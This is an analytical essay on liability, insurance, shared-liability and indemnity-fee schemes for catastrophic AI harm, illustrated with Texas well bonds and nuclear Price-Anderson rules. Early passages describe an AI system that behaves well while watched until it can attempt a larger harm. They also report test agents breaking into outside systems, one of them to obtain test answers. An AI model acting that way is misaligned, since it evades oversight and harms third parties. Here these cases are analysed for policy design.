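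The prospect of liability for near misses can deter developers even if none occurs. A company that feared a $20 billion award might take enough care to avoid both the near miss and the catastrophe. But it might instead remove the visible faults and leave the underlying danger. Weil's formula discourages a company from preventing only some small accidents this way, but if it prevents all of them, nobody can sue and it pays nothing.

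A very capable AI system could do this without help from its developer. If it understood that people would shut it down over a small theft, it might behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding at something bigger. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a similar worry that the most capable systems might either cause no trouble or get away with it. Weil replied that some systems would act too early, because they cared only about a short-term goal or expected developers to change their goals if they waited, and that others would fail. He conceded that nobody knows how common such cases will be, and that dangers without near misses need other policies.

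Misuse by people may give more warning. Terrorists who try to make a weapon with a model's help can fail, injure a few people or get caught, and all of this can happen without any evidence of the model's own intentions. But if police stop them before they hurt anybody, there may be no injured plaintiff to sue.

### Would the 2026 break-ins qualify?

In several incidents in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents that developers were testing entered outside organisations' computer systems. The incidents show that, at least for now, AI systems can cause limited harm in ways that suggest a larger danger.

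An organisation seeking Weil's punitive damages would first need an ordinary claim. If it had spent money investigating the break-in and rebuilding its servers but suffered no physical damage, a court could treat those costs as pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan would have courts allow negligence claims for economic harm when a model does something closely resembling serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into a company's servers would probably qualify. He would also let a jury infer negligence from the model's behaviour, without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

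The elasticity would probably be high, because stronger isolation, closer monitoring and a quicker way to shut agents down would have made the break-ins less likely and would also help against an agent that attacked a power grid.

The size of N is much less clear. An agent that hacks a company to find the answers to a test has shown that it can and will break rules, but not that it would shut down hospitals. Weil accepts that a developer might owe little if it could show good reason to have been confident that its system had only narrow goals. The developer's records would be important evidence, including any records of similar behaviour in the past. A developer that repeated the test after one escape, without better isolation, would find it much harder to deny recklessness.

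Suppose a victim spent $5 million on repairs, and a jury found that the test had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. N would be $100 million, or 20 times the compensation. A judge who followed *State Farm* might reduce the punitive damages to $45 million or less. A large developer could easily pay even the full $100 million, so due process would limit this award well before the developer's wealth did.

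The victim might also prefer not to sue. Its losses may be small compared with the cost of a lawsuit, and it may want to keep working with the developer.

Many lawsuits in the first major group over general-purpose AI models allege that chatbots contributed to suicides, according to Ramakrishnan. Several complaints allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to release a model before Google's. If the plaintiffs prove this, a jury might award punitive damages for recklessness under existing law. In the case over the death of Adam Raine, a teenage boy, OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions. Punitive damages in these cases would be for deaths that have already happened, so courts could award them without deciding whether they can charge a company for the risk of a catastrophe.

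## Would compulsory insurance or shared liability close the gap?

Courts can award punitive damages for a near miss only after one happens. A government could instead make developers buy liability insurance before they release a system, as most American states require of drivers. A firm with few assets would then pay for the danger every year through its premium, even if nothing went wrong.

### How could insurance make a poor firm careful?

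Suppose a haulage company owns $2 million of assets and has a 1% chance each year of a chemical spill that would cause $20 million of harm. Stronger tanks costing $50,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $100,000 of harm a year. But the company can't lose more than $2 million, so the tanks would save it only $10,000 a year, and it doesn't buy them.

Suppose the law requires $20 million of cover. If the insurer inspects the tanks and charges the average loss, stronger tanks reduce the premium from $200,000 to $100,000, and the company buys them. If the insurer can't tell which tanks the company uses, the premium is the same either way. The company has even less reason to buy stronger tanks than before the requirement, because the insurer would pay for the whole spill.

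Shavell finds both effects in his model of compulsory insurance. In *Minimum Asset Requirements And Compulsory Liability Insurances* (2004), he adds that if insurers can't observe care, it may be better to require firms to own a minimum amount of assets, since the firms would then risk their own money.

| Requirement | Yearly saving from stronger tanks | Does the company buy them? |
|---|---|---|
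| None | $10,000 | No |
| $20 million of insurance, with inspections | $100,000 | Yes |
| $20 million of insurance, without inspections | Nothing | No |
| $12 million of assets | $60,000 | Yes, if it can raise the money |

Either requirement can shut out a firm whose work is worth the risk. The haulage company might be unable to raise another $10 million, however useful its deliveries are. But in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh change Shavell's model so that care makes an accident smaller instead of less likely, and find that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties can be the best policy.

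Even a premium that is the same with or without the stronger tanks can affect whether the company stays open. If the company earns $150,000 a year before insurance, a $200,000 premium will make it close. Without the stronger tanks, it was causing $200,000 of expected harm a year, so society gains from the closure unless the company's customers lose more than $50,000 a year.

### Did compulsory cover work in Texas?

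The best evidence on such a requirement comes from Texas. An oil or gas well that no longer produces can pollute groundwater until somebody plugs it with cement, and small producers often went out of business without plugging their wells. In 2001, the state legislature required every producer to have a bond. Most producers bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the producer left pollution or unplugged wells behind. Unlike an ordinary liability insurer, the seller of a bond can reclaim what it pays from the producer, so the producer's assets stay at risk.

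According to Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), a producer with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond. Safe producers typically paid 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value each year, or $250 to $625 on a bond that size. Producers with weak finances or bad safety records could pay more than 10%, and some also had to put up collateral.

Many small producers left the industry. The table shows the share that left in each year beginning in March, based on Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. The rule took effect gradually over the year that began in March 2002.

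| Producers by size | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule almost certainly caused most of this increase. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, and the state had fixed the renewal dates long before. Exits rose as the renewals began and fell when they ended. Louisiana, which has a similar industry, had no comparable increase.

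The producers that left had broken environmental rules 42% more often per well than those that stayed. Other operators took over most of the departing producers' sites. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) finds that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

Pollution fell too. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by departing producers dropped from about 16 a month to about three, and violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the improvement came from small producers, while large ones hardly changed. This fits the theory, because large producers already had enough assets to lose.

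The result for blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, is harder to believe. Blowouts fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana for comparison. But in his earlier work, the small firms that produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas accounted for only about 40% of blowouts. Even if the rule had stopped all of those, the total would have fallen by only about 40%, so large firms must also have had fewer blowouts, probably for some other reason. An insurer that had sold a $25,000 bond also had little reason to care how bad a blowout was, since one can cost tens of millions of dollars.

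Small bonds also leave the state with much of the cost of plugging wells. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) gives a typical cost of $20,000 to $180,000 per well, so a $25,000 bond for ten wells might pay to plug only one. The paper, which covers four states including Texas, also found that idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged within five years if they had changed hands. The results were worst for sales to small firms, which suggests that some sellers were getting rid of the liability.

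*Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) puts the state's bill for abandoned wells at a record $202 million. Cowan's institute favours a shift away from fossil fuels, but the estimate comes from the state regulator. Texas therefore offers good evidence that compulsory cover drives out firms that were relying on bankruptcy to escape liability, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents whose damages far exceed the cover.

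### Would $20 billion of cover be enough for an AI developer?

Suppose an AI start-up has $5 billion of assets, and the law requires it to carry $20 billion of insurance, which Trout thinks is the most any company has bought. As in the earlier example, its system has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a $200 million safeguard would halve that chance.

If the insurer sets the premium at the expected loss and takes the safeguard into account, the premium falls from $40 million to $20 million. The safeguard also reduces the start-up's expected loss of its own assets by $5 million, so it saves the start-up $25 million a year in total. That is five times what it would save without insurance, but only an eighth of the safeguard's cost. The start-up would need about $195 billion of cover before the safeguard paid for itself.

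Real insurers charge more than the average loss. If this one charged six times that amount, as Berkshire Hathaway did for Californian earthquakes, and reduced the whole premium in proportion to the risk, the safeguard would save the start-up $125 million, which still isn't enough. The premium would probably fall by less, because most of it would pay investors for tying up their money, and the insurer might need $20 billion available whether the chance of disaster was 0.2% or 0.1%.

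If investors wanted a 5% return on that capital, it would cost $1 billion a year. The start-up would pay $1.04 billion for its cover without the safeguard and $1.02 billion with it. A careful developer would therefore pay almost as much as a careless one, which makes the premium a tax on running the system at all. The tax isn't excessive, since the expected harm without the safeguard is $2 billion a year.

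The insurer could refuse to cover anyone without the safeguard, but competition would make that difficult. Another insurer could drop the condition, charge $20 million more, and save the start-up $180 million a year overall.

The insurer also has no financial interest in losses above its limit. It would offer no discount for a measure that limited losses from the disaster to $300 billion, because it would pay $20 billion with or without the measure.

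Insurers can still reduce the larger danger if the same weakness causes smaller accidents. Suppose poor isolation of the start-up's test systems also creates a 10% chance each year of a $4 billion accident, and the $200 million safeguard halves that chance too. The premium would fall by another $200 million, so the start-up would buy the safeguard.

This works only if the smaller accidents are frequent and costly enough. If their chance were 1%, the extra saving would be only $20 million. Precautions against the smaller accidents must also help prevent the catastrophe. An insurer that mostly paid claims over bad legal advice from chatbots would press the developer to improve that advice, which might take engineers away from work on isolation.

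### Could a specialised insurer do better?

Trout favours a mandate that covers only catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to exclude, rather than a broad one. He argues that customers already press developers to fix routine faults, but other people who could be harmed have no such influence. He would have one specialised insurer cover the few leading developers, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures.

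Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, compares an AI mutual with a fire insurer. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from every house that doesn't burn. An AI mutual would similarly have a reason to pay for safety research that several developers could use. It would also avoid the problem of a competing insurer offering cover without requiring the same safeguards.

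Trout would not let developers meet the requirement through their own captive insurers, which Google and Microsoft already have. A captive can't act as an independent check on its owner, and it doesn't help coordinate the industry. If developers won't form a mutual, he suggests the government could require catastrophic cover and more or less force insurers to provide it together.

A mutual would do more to solve the problem of shared benefits than that of limited cover. In an earlier example, $3 billion a year of research would halve the risk at five developers. A mutual that covered each of them for $20 billion would save an average of $100 million a year in claims. That is five times what an insurer covering one developer would save, but only a thirtieth of the cost of the research. The mutual might pay for shared safety tests or a database of accidents, but its savings on claims would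 not justify funding the research.

Trout has a better argument for cases where an insurer can't judge precautions accurately. The premium would still rise with the developer's size and the scale of its releases, so developers would have to pay in advance for growing fast, as the start-up does in the example above.

He also credits insurers with part of a 50% fall in American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers clearly liable for them. Machines and working practices changed a great deal in those years, so it is hard to tell how much insurers contributed. Because workplace injuries were common, insurers could quickly learn which factories were dangerous. They would have much less evidence about which AI developer was most likely to cause a catastrophe.

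### What does cyber insurance suggest?

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff draw the opposite lesson from cyber insurance. They expect liability insurers to price AI cover in ways that give developers little reason to become safer. Trout disagrees with their conclusion but accepts several of the difficulties they raise.

Cyber insurers long relied on customers to describe their own security in annual questionnaires, a poor way to track a risk that changed every month. Insurers have also sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This made the company less likely to lose a lawsuit, but also less likely to learn how the hackers got in.

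The same temptation would exist in AI insurance. The insurer of the $5 billion start-up expects to pay $40 million a year. Lawyers who could defeat a quarter of claims would save it $10 million a year on average. The safeguard would save the insurer $20 million but cost the start-up $200 million.

Trout would reduce this temptation by making developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault and requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices. Lawyers could still argue about causation and the size of the loss, but evidence of carelessness would matter less. He also points out that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and require protections such as a second proof of identity at login. An AI insurer could likewise test a developer's systems by attacking them, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor to destruction.

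That reasonably answers the complaint about questionnaires, but it is less convincing for catastrophes. A cyber insurer receives many claims each year, so it can check whether the protections it requires work. An AI insurer might go decades without a catastrophe claim, and a system that passed its tests might behave differently after release.

### Would strict liability make victims pay twice?

Most of these schemes work better with strict liability, but in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), law professor Mark Geistfeld warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect. He points out that many victims already have their own insurance, so strict liability would make AI companies insure some of the same injuries again and recover the cost through higher prices.

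Suppose injuries from a medical AI system would cost a patient $20 a year on average, which the patient's health insurance already covers. If strict liability adds $25 a year to the price of using the system, and the health premium doesn't fall, the patient is worse off unless strict liability also prevents at least $25 worth of harm a year. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability may improve safety where negligence is hard to prove, but he objects that its supporters have left the extra insurance out of the calculation.

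The objection is strongest for ordinary injuries, but few people have insurance against the collapse of a national power grid. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, total insurance payments came to less than a tenth of the lost output, so a developer's insurance would duplicate little of the cover victims already had. Trout's narrow mandate therefore largely avoids the problem, although a broad requirement to insure every harm from AI would not.

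### What if developers had to pay for one another's disasters?

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one developer can't pay all the damages it owes, the rest of the industry should pay the remainder. The proposal is based on the guaranty associations that American states set up for insurance. When an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state contribute towards its customers' claims.

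Under Ben Gil Friedman's proposal, a developer that caused a catastrophe would normally have to use up all its own money first. The other developers would then share the remaining damages according to how risky each was. Regulators might estimate riskiness from a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

Suppose the $5 billion start-up has four rivals, and victims could collect $50 billion from each. The table compares the proposal with compulsory insurance, assuming that the insurer charges a premium equal to the average loss and that victims can claim for the whole $1 trillion.

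| Policy | Victims could collect | Safeguard saves the start-up | Safeguard saves its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $5 billion | $5 million a year | Nothing |
| $20 billion of compulsory insurance | $25 billion | $25 million a year | Nothing |
| Shared liability | $205 billion | $5 million a year | $200 million a year |
| Both | $225 billion | $25 million a year | $200 million a year |

Shared liability raises compensation far more than compulsory insurance does. Its effect on prevention is less certain because the start-up still saves only $5 million by buying the safeguard. But the five companies together would save $205 million, slightly more than the safeguard costs, so the rivals could profitably pay for most of it.

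The deal would need all four rivals, because if one refused, the other three and the start-up would save only $155 million. Each rival would therefore be tempted to hold out for a smaller contribution. The rivals would also need to know enough about the start-up's system to recognise that the safeguard was worth buying, and the start-up might not want to share that information.

Friedman hopes developers would overcome such obstacles by agreeing on safety practices, paying for outside audits and sharing tools that make AI systems easier to control. A developer that gave away a useful safety tool would reduce what it expects to pay for other companies' disasters. He suggests an antitrust exemption to make clear that competitors could cooperate in this way.

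Shared liability doesn't weaken the start-up's incentives if the start-up has to spend its own money first. If the rivals began to pay after the first $2 billion, the start-up would save only $2 million a year by buying the safeguard. Friedman still considers having the rivals pay sooner, because bankruptcy could destroy a company close to an important safety discovery. He would then make the company repay its rivals over time.

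Careful developers could lose out, because each rival would expect to pay $100 million a year for the start-up's possible disaster, however safe its own systems were. Computing power and revenue are poor measures of how well a company tests its models, so a large, careful developer might owe more than a small, reckless one. A formula that rewarded good precautions would be fairer, but regulators would need the detailed knowledge that the proposal is meant to make unnecessary.

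The rivals would also have a strong reason to keep the start-up out of the market, because closing it would save them $400 million a year, twice as much as making it buy the safeguard. An antitrust exemption could make it easier for them to set standards that only large companies could meet. Society would gain from the closure if the start-up's system brought less than $1.2 billion of benefits a year, the combined cost of the safeguard and the remaining expected harm, but the rivals would save the same $400 million even if the benefits were $10 billion.

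Compulsory insurance can also favour large companies, as it did in Texas. That probably helped there, because the small producers that left the market had worse records. But the largest AI developers generally build the most capable systems, so driving out small ones might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

A trillion-dollar claim would also take everything victims could collect from all five developers, including any that had done nothing wrong. Congress would have even more reason to intervene than it had for the airlines in 2001, because a single disaster would threaten every leading AI company. Developers that expected Congress to intervene would have less reason to watch one another. Legislators could instead cap each rival's share at, say, $10 billion. The companies would be more likely to survive, but victims could collect only $45 billion, and the safeguard would save the rivals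 just $40 million a year.

### Could AI developers copy shipowners?

Shipowners have shared their largest liabilities for more than a century. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) traces their mutual clubs to 1855, soon after a British law exposed them to new claims that ordinary insurers didn't want to cover. Twelve clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They inspect ships and advise on crew training, and they can charge more or refuse cover if an owner ignores their safety rules.

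The clubs can also call on their members for more money, up to a total of about $9 billion, when a claim exceeds the $3.1 billion that their pool and reinsurance can pay. This is a form of shared liability, but the shipowners agreed to it in advance and can decide through their clubs whom to admit.

Romana Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and recruitment. Companies that sell or use AI systems would have to join once they passed a certain size. Victims could claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could then recover the money from a member that had been negligent or broken its rules. Each pool might pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurance would cover losses above that.

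These pools could quickly compensate people harmed by a biased hiring system or a faulty diagnosis. A careful company would contribute less, which is fairer than dividing the bill according to computing power. But the limits suit accidents costing millions or perhaps a few billion dollars. Even the shipowners' $9 billion would cover less than 1% of a trillion-dollar disaster.

Shipping also has far more companies to share a loss. When the *Dali* destroyed the Key Bridge, most shipowners could keep trading and help pay for the damage. An AI mutual might have only five or six large members, and if one of them caused a catastrophe, the others could lose customers just as the mutual asked them for money.

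## Should the state insure or regulate the risk above the limit?

In the 1950s, electricity companies warned Congress that they would abandon nuclear power unless it limited their liability, because a reactor accident could cost far more than they and their insurers could pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, insurers covered about the first $60 million of an accident, the government promised another $500 million, and nobody owed the victims anything above $560 million. The nuclear industry has since taken over almost all of the government's share.

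### How do nuclear operators share the cost of an accident?

Each site with a large reactor must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that private insurers will sell it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium at about $1.5 million per site in 2025. If an accident costs more than $500 million, every operator in the country must pay a "retrospective premium", including those whose reactors are undamaged. The federal rules in eCFR's *Title 10* set the maximum at $158,026,000 per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge.

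| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Operators of all 95 reactors in the plan | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same operators | $0.75 billion |
| Total, which is also the liability cap | | $16.3 billion |
| Harm above the cap | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount |

An operator can't owe more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Congress can advance the money in the meantime, and the operators repay it with interest. Each operator must show every year that it could pay its share, for example with a letter of credit or enough spare cash. If it still fails to pay, the commission can pay on its behalf and place a lien on its property. This is much more reliable than counting on the members of an AI mutual to have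 money left after a disaster.

For harm above the cap, Congress has promised to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate victims fully and promptly. According to OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, the President must propose ways to pay within 90 days after a court finds that damages may exceed the cap. Congress could then tax nuclear operators or use general tax revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the law doesn't specify where the money would come from. Victims would therefore depend on what a future Congress considered necessary.

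The Congressional Research Service also describes the government as indemnifying operators above the cap, or paying what they owe. But the statute now requires this only for operators that must carry less than $560 million of cover, such as those with small reactors. The cap protects the owner of a large reactor, who owes nothing above it.

In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The largest set of claims so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families cash for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend, and some did. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million, roughly half the insurance available at the time.

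A much larger accident would test the arrangement properly. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors at one American site released radiation, as three did at Fukushima, the cap would be $47.8 billion, about half the damage to the public that it reports for Fukushima.

### Does the cap make nuclear operators careless?

Suppose a company with one reactor causes an accident that costs the public $16.3 billion. Its insurers pay $500 million and the company pays $165.9 million, about 1% of the total. A company with one undamaged reactor elsewhere also pays $165.9 million. The company at fault would lose its reactor, but causing the accident does not increase its share of the damages.

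An environmental group, a labour union and 40 people living near two planned plants challenged the original $560 million cap. A federal judge ruled it unconstitutional, partly because it encouraged irresponsibility. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It reasoned that the cap didn't weaken the government's detailed review of every application to build or run a reactor, and that an operator would still fear losing its own plant and going bankrupt.

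The Court also held that the Act gave victims a "reasonably just substitute" for an ordinary lawsuit. They had a guaranteed fund and didn't have to prove fault, whereas a company with unlimited liability might run out of money after paying the first few claims. But the Court asked only whether Congress had acted rationally, and it acknowledged that any cap would be somewhat arbitrary, so the ruling is weak evidence that $560 million was enough.

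Economists have tried to estimate how large a subsidy the cap provides. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office defined the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the cap, which was then about $10 billion. It estimated that the subsidy was probably less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new nuclear plant. Grist attributes a much higher estimate to the government's Energy Information Administration, $30 million per reactor per year in 1991 dollars. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so this would be about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or several per cent of the cost. The size of the subsidy depends mostly on the probability of an accident that exceeds the cap, and there have been too few accidents to measure that probability.

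Both estimates may also use the wrong comparison. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, reports the economist Geoffrey Rothwell's view that the Act has involved no direct subsidy and that many operators are worth less than the cap. Without the Act, such an operator would have had little reason to buy full cover, because bankruptcy would already have limited its losses. The cap therefore gives it less than the official definition suggests. A 2002 article in Regulation, the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine, still counts the Act among the industry's implicit subsidies, which is fair to the extent that limited liability is itself a subsidy for dangerous businesses.

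Sharing the cost of accidents may also have led operators to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares what it learns. In one case Trout describes, a company ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute took them to the company's board and the government regulator. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. This supports Friedman's hope that developers who share liability would police one another. But Trout also credits peer pressure, the industry's fragile public reputation and the constant threat of tougher regulation, so it's hard to tell how much the shared payments contributed.

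### Would a nuclear-style cap suit AI developers?

Trout would adapt the nuclear rules for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable, not even a power company that had used the AI system carelessly. This would reduce litigation and let insurers commit all their capacity to the developer instead of dividing it among everyone the victims might sue.

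He argues that a cap needn't weaken deterrence much, because a developer's wealth already limits what it can lose. A developer has more at stake than before if the cap is well above its wealth and it must also buy insurance. He adds that raising the cap far above $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful, since extra spending on safety would achieve little.

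That last claim depends on how quickly extra spending on precautions stops reducing the risk. In the earlier model, each additional $200 million a year halves the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. A developer that could lose $200 billion would spend $94 million a year, while one that could lose the full $1 trillion would spend $559 million and make the disaster about a fifth as likely. Trout offers no measurements showing that real precautions stop helping sooner than the model assumes.

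Weil thinks the nuclear model is wrong for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so Congress could limit liability and rely on safety rules instead. But he thinks no rules short of a ban would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He therefore thinks developers should bear the risk of a catastrophe themselves or through private insurers, because developers are the ones who might discover how to prevent it. He says the nuclear model makes sense only for people who value liability mainly as a way to compensate victims.

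Weil's objection is right for a cap as low as the nuclear one. If a developer with a W of $150 billion could lose at most $16.3 billion, the $200 million safeguard would save it $16 million a year in expected damages instead of $150 million. The Supreme Court's answer in *Duke Power* wouldn't help much here, because it relied on a licensing process that American AI developers don't go through. The objection is weaker against a cap above W, which excuses only damages that the developer couldn't have paid. Neither cap makes the developer take into account the harm above W, which Trout addresses in a separate proposal.

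### Could the state charge developers for the harm they couldn't pay?

Under that proposal, the government would insure developers against the part of a catastrophe that private insurers can't cover. Developers would have to pay a fee, based on the expected harm, for each training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. Trout argues that the government is already an unpaid insurer, because it can't credibly promise to abandon the victims of a major disaster or let an essential industry collapse. The fee would at least make developers pay for that protection.

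Suppose the developer in the running example has a W of $150 billion. Victims of a $1 trillion disaster could collect that much, leaving $850 billion uncovered. The state charges a yearly fee equal to the probability of the disaster times $850 billion.

| Developer's yearly cost | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | nothing | $200 million |
| Expected damages | $300 million | $150 million |
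| State fee | $1.7 billion | $850 million |
| Total | $2 billion | $1.2 billion |

The safeguard saves the developer $850 million in fees and $150 million in expected damages. Together these equal the $1 billion of harm it prevents, so the developer buys it. The fee also gives the developer a reason to make a disaster smaller. If the developer limited how many power companies depended on one system, and this cut the harm from $1 trillion to $300 billion, the fee without the safeguard would fall from $1.7 billion to $300 million. The developer would still have to pay victims everything it could.

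The developer would install this safeguard even if the probabilities weren't very accurate. Expected damages already account for $150 million of the $200 million it needs to save, so the fee has to fall by only a little over $50 million. The experts could underestimate the danger by a factor of 16 and the developer would still buy the safeguard. An error that large would matter much more for the decision to run the system at all, because with a fee of about $100 million, many projects would continue even though they cost society more than they were worth.

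However, the fee must depend on whether the developer has the safeguard. Trout criticises the government's indemnity fee for nuclear operators because it depends on a plant's maximum power. The statute sets it at $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of heat, whatever the operator does about safety. But he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, which could have the same fault. If every system of a given size cost $1.7 billion to indemnify, installing the safeguard wouldn't lower the developer's fee, so the developer wouldn't buy it. To avoid this, the government would have to ask the experts separately about systems with and without the safeguard, then check that developers kept using it after they had paid.

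### How could the government get honest estimates of the danger?

Developers know more about their systems than the government does, but they would pay more if they admitted to a greater danger. Trout would survey developers together with independent experts, and pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

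score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric mean. Suppose respondents are asked whether a certain kind of system has more than a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. Forty per cent say yes, and they predict on average that 35% of respondents will say yes. The other 60% say no, and predict that 20% will say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction |
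|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 25% | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| No | 60% | 74% | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The last column is a penalty for inaccurate predictions, which would be zero for somebody who predicted exactly 40%. Each person's payment depends on the sum of the two scores.

The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who thinks the danger is high expects more "yes" answers than someone who thinks it is low. The first person therefore thinks the average prediction for "yes" is too low and that "yes" will probably be more common than predicted. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks the danger is low expects "no" to score best. Honest answers score best on average, provided that people expect most others to be honest too.

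If nearly all the experts share a mistaken theory, the method pays them for reporting it honestly. Trout cites studies that support the method but says it needs more testing.

The developers' conflict of interest is a harder problem, because a lower estimate could save a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. Trout suggests making the payments very large, or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. The second approach removes the developer's reason to understate the danger but gives it a reason to exaggerate, since high estimates would still raise its rivals' fees. He would also have independent experts make up most of the respondents, fine developers that coordinated their answers, and reward people who reported the coordination. With enough independent experts, a few dishonest developers would hardly move the average, but the survey would capture less of what only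 developers know.

### Where would the fees go?

Trout recommends spending the fees on AI programmes that benefit the public, including safety research. He would fund that research through quadratic financing, a matching method that gives more public money to projects with more supporters. The government adds up the square roots of the private contributions, squares the result, and tops up the project to that amount. If one developer gives $50 million, the project gets no public money. If five developers give $10 million each, the government adds $200 million, for a total of $250 million.

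In an earlier example, $3 billion a year of research would halve the risk at five developers, but no single developer had enough reason to pay for it. With this matching formula, each could give $120 million and the government would add $2.4 billion. If all five had a W of $150 billion, the research would save each of them $1 billion a year in fees and expected damages. A developer could easily abuse the formula by splitting $50 million among five apparently separate contributors, which would turn it into $250 million. Trout accepts that the formula would need protection against fraud and collusion.

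Saving the fees for victims instead of spending them would add little to compensation, since a fee of $850 million a year would take a thousand years to build up $850 billion. The government would have to borrow most of the money after a disaster, as Britain did for bombed houses. The $850 billion is less than a fifth of what the federal government collects in a year, so the government could probably pay if the disaster left the economy and the tax system working.

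No government could compensate anybody for human extinction, as Trout acknowledges. The fee would then be only a tax on the risk. It could still deter developers, because they would pay it before any disaster and would save money by reducing the danger. But the amount would be extremely uncertain, because experts could easily disagree about the probability by more than a factor of ten. At the $10 million per life used earlier, the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. A 1 in 1 million yearly chance would justify a fee of $3.4 billion, while a 1 in 100,000 chance would justify $34 billion.

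Trout prefers the fee to Weil's punitive damages partly because developers would know in advance which dangers raise their costs. The survey would also partly answer Weil's objection that AI risk is too hard to measure to be taxed. But expert opinion, though good enough to justify cheap safeguards, is a weak basis for a $34 billion charge.

### What would happen with a shield and no fund?

An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have limited developers' liability without giving victims anything in exchange. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it as SB 3444 in February 2026. A developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before releasing the model.

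A critical harm would be the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. An AI model would also need to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. An AI system that sabotaged a power grid on its own could therefore qualify, while an ordinary software fault probably wouldn't.

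The bill contains no compensation fund and no duty to buy insurance. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer whose carelessness let its system destroy $900 million of property could owe $900 million, but with the shield it would owe nothing if the damage reached $1 billion. The developer in the running example would save nothing in damages by installing the $200 million safeguard, unless a court considered the omission reckless. The bill requires developers to describe their precautions but doesn't specify which are good enough, so a developer could omit the safeguard from its protocol and still qualify for the shield.

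In exchange for its liability cap, a nuclear operator must carry insurance, contribute to the cost of other operators' accidents and give up most of its legal defences. The Supreme Court upheld the cap partly because victims were guaranteed a compensation fund, although it did not decide whether the Constitution requires any substitute for the damages they lose. SB 3444 mainly required AI developers to provide documents in exchange for protection from liability. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses similar thresholds to make developers strictly liable for the largest disasters instead of protecting them.

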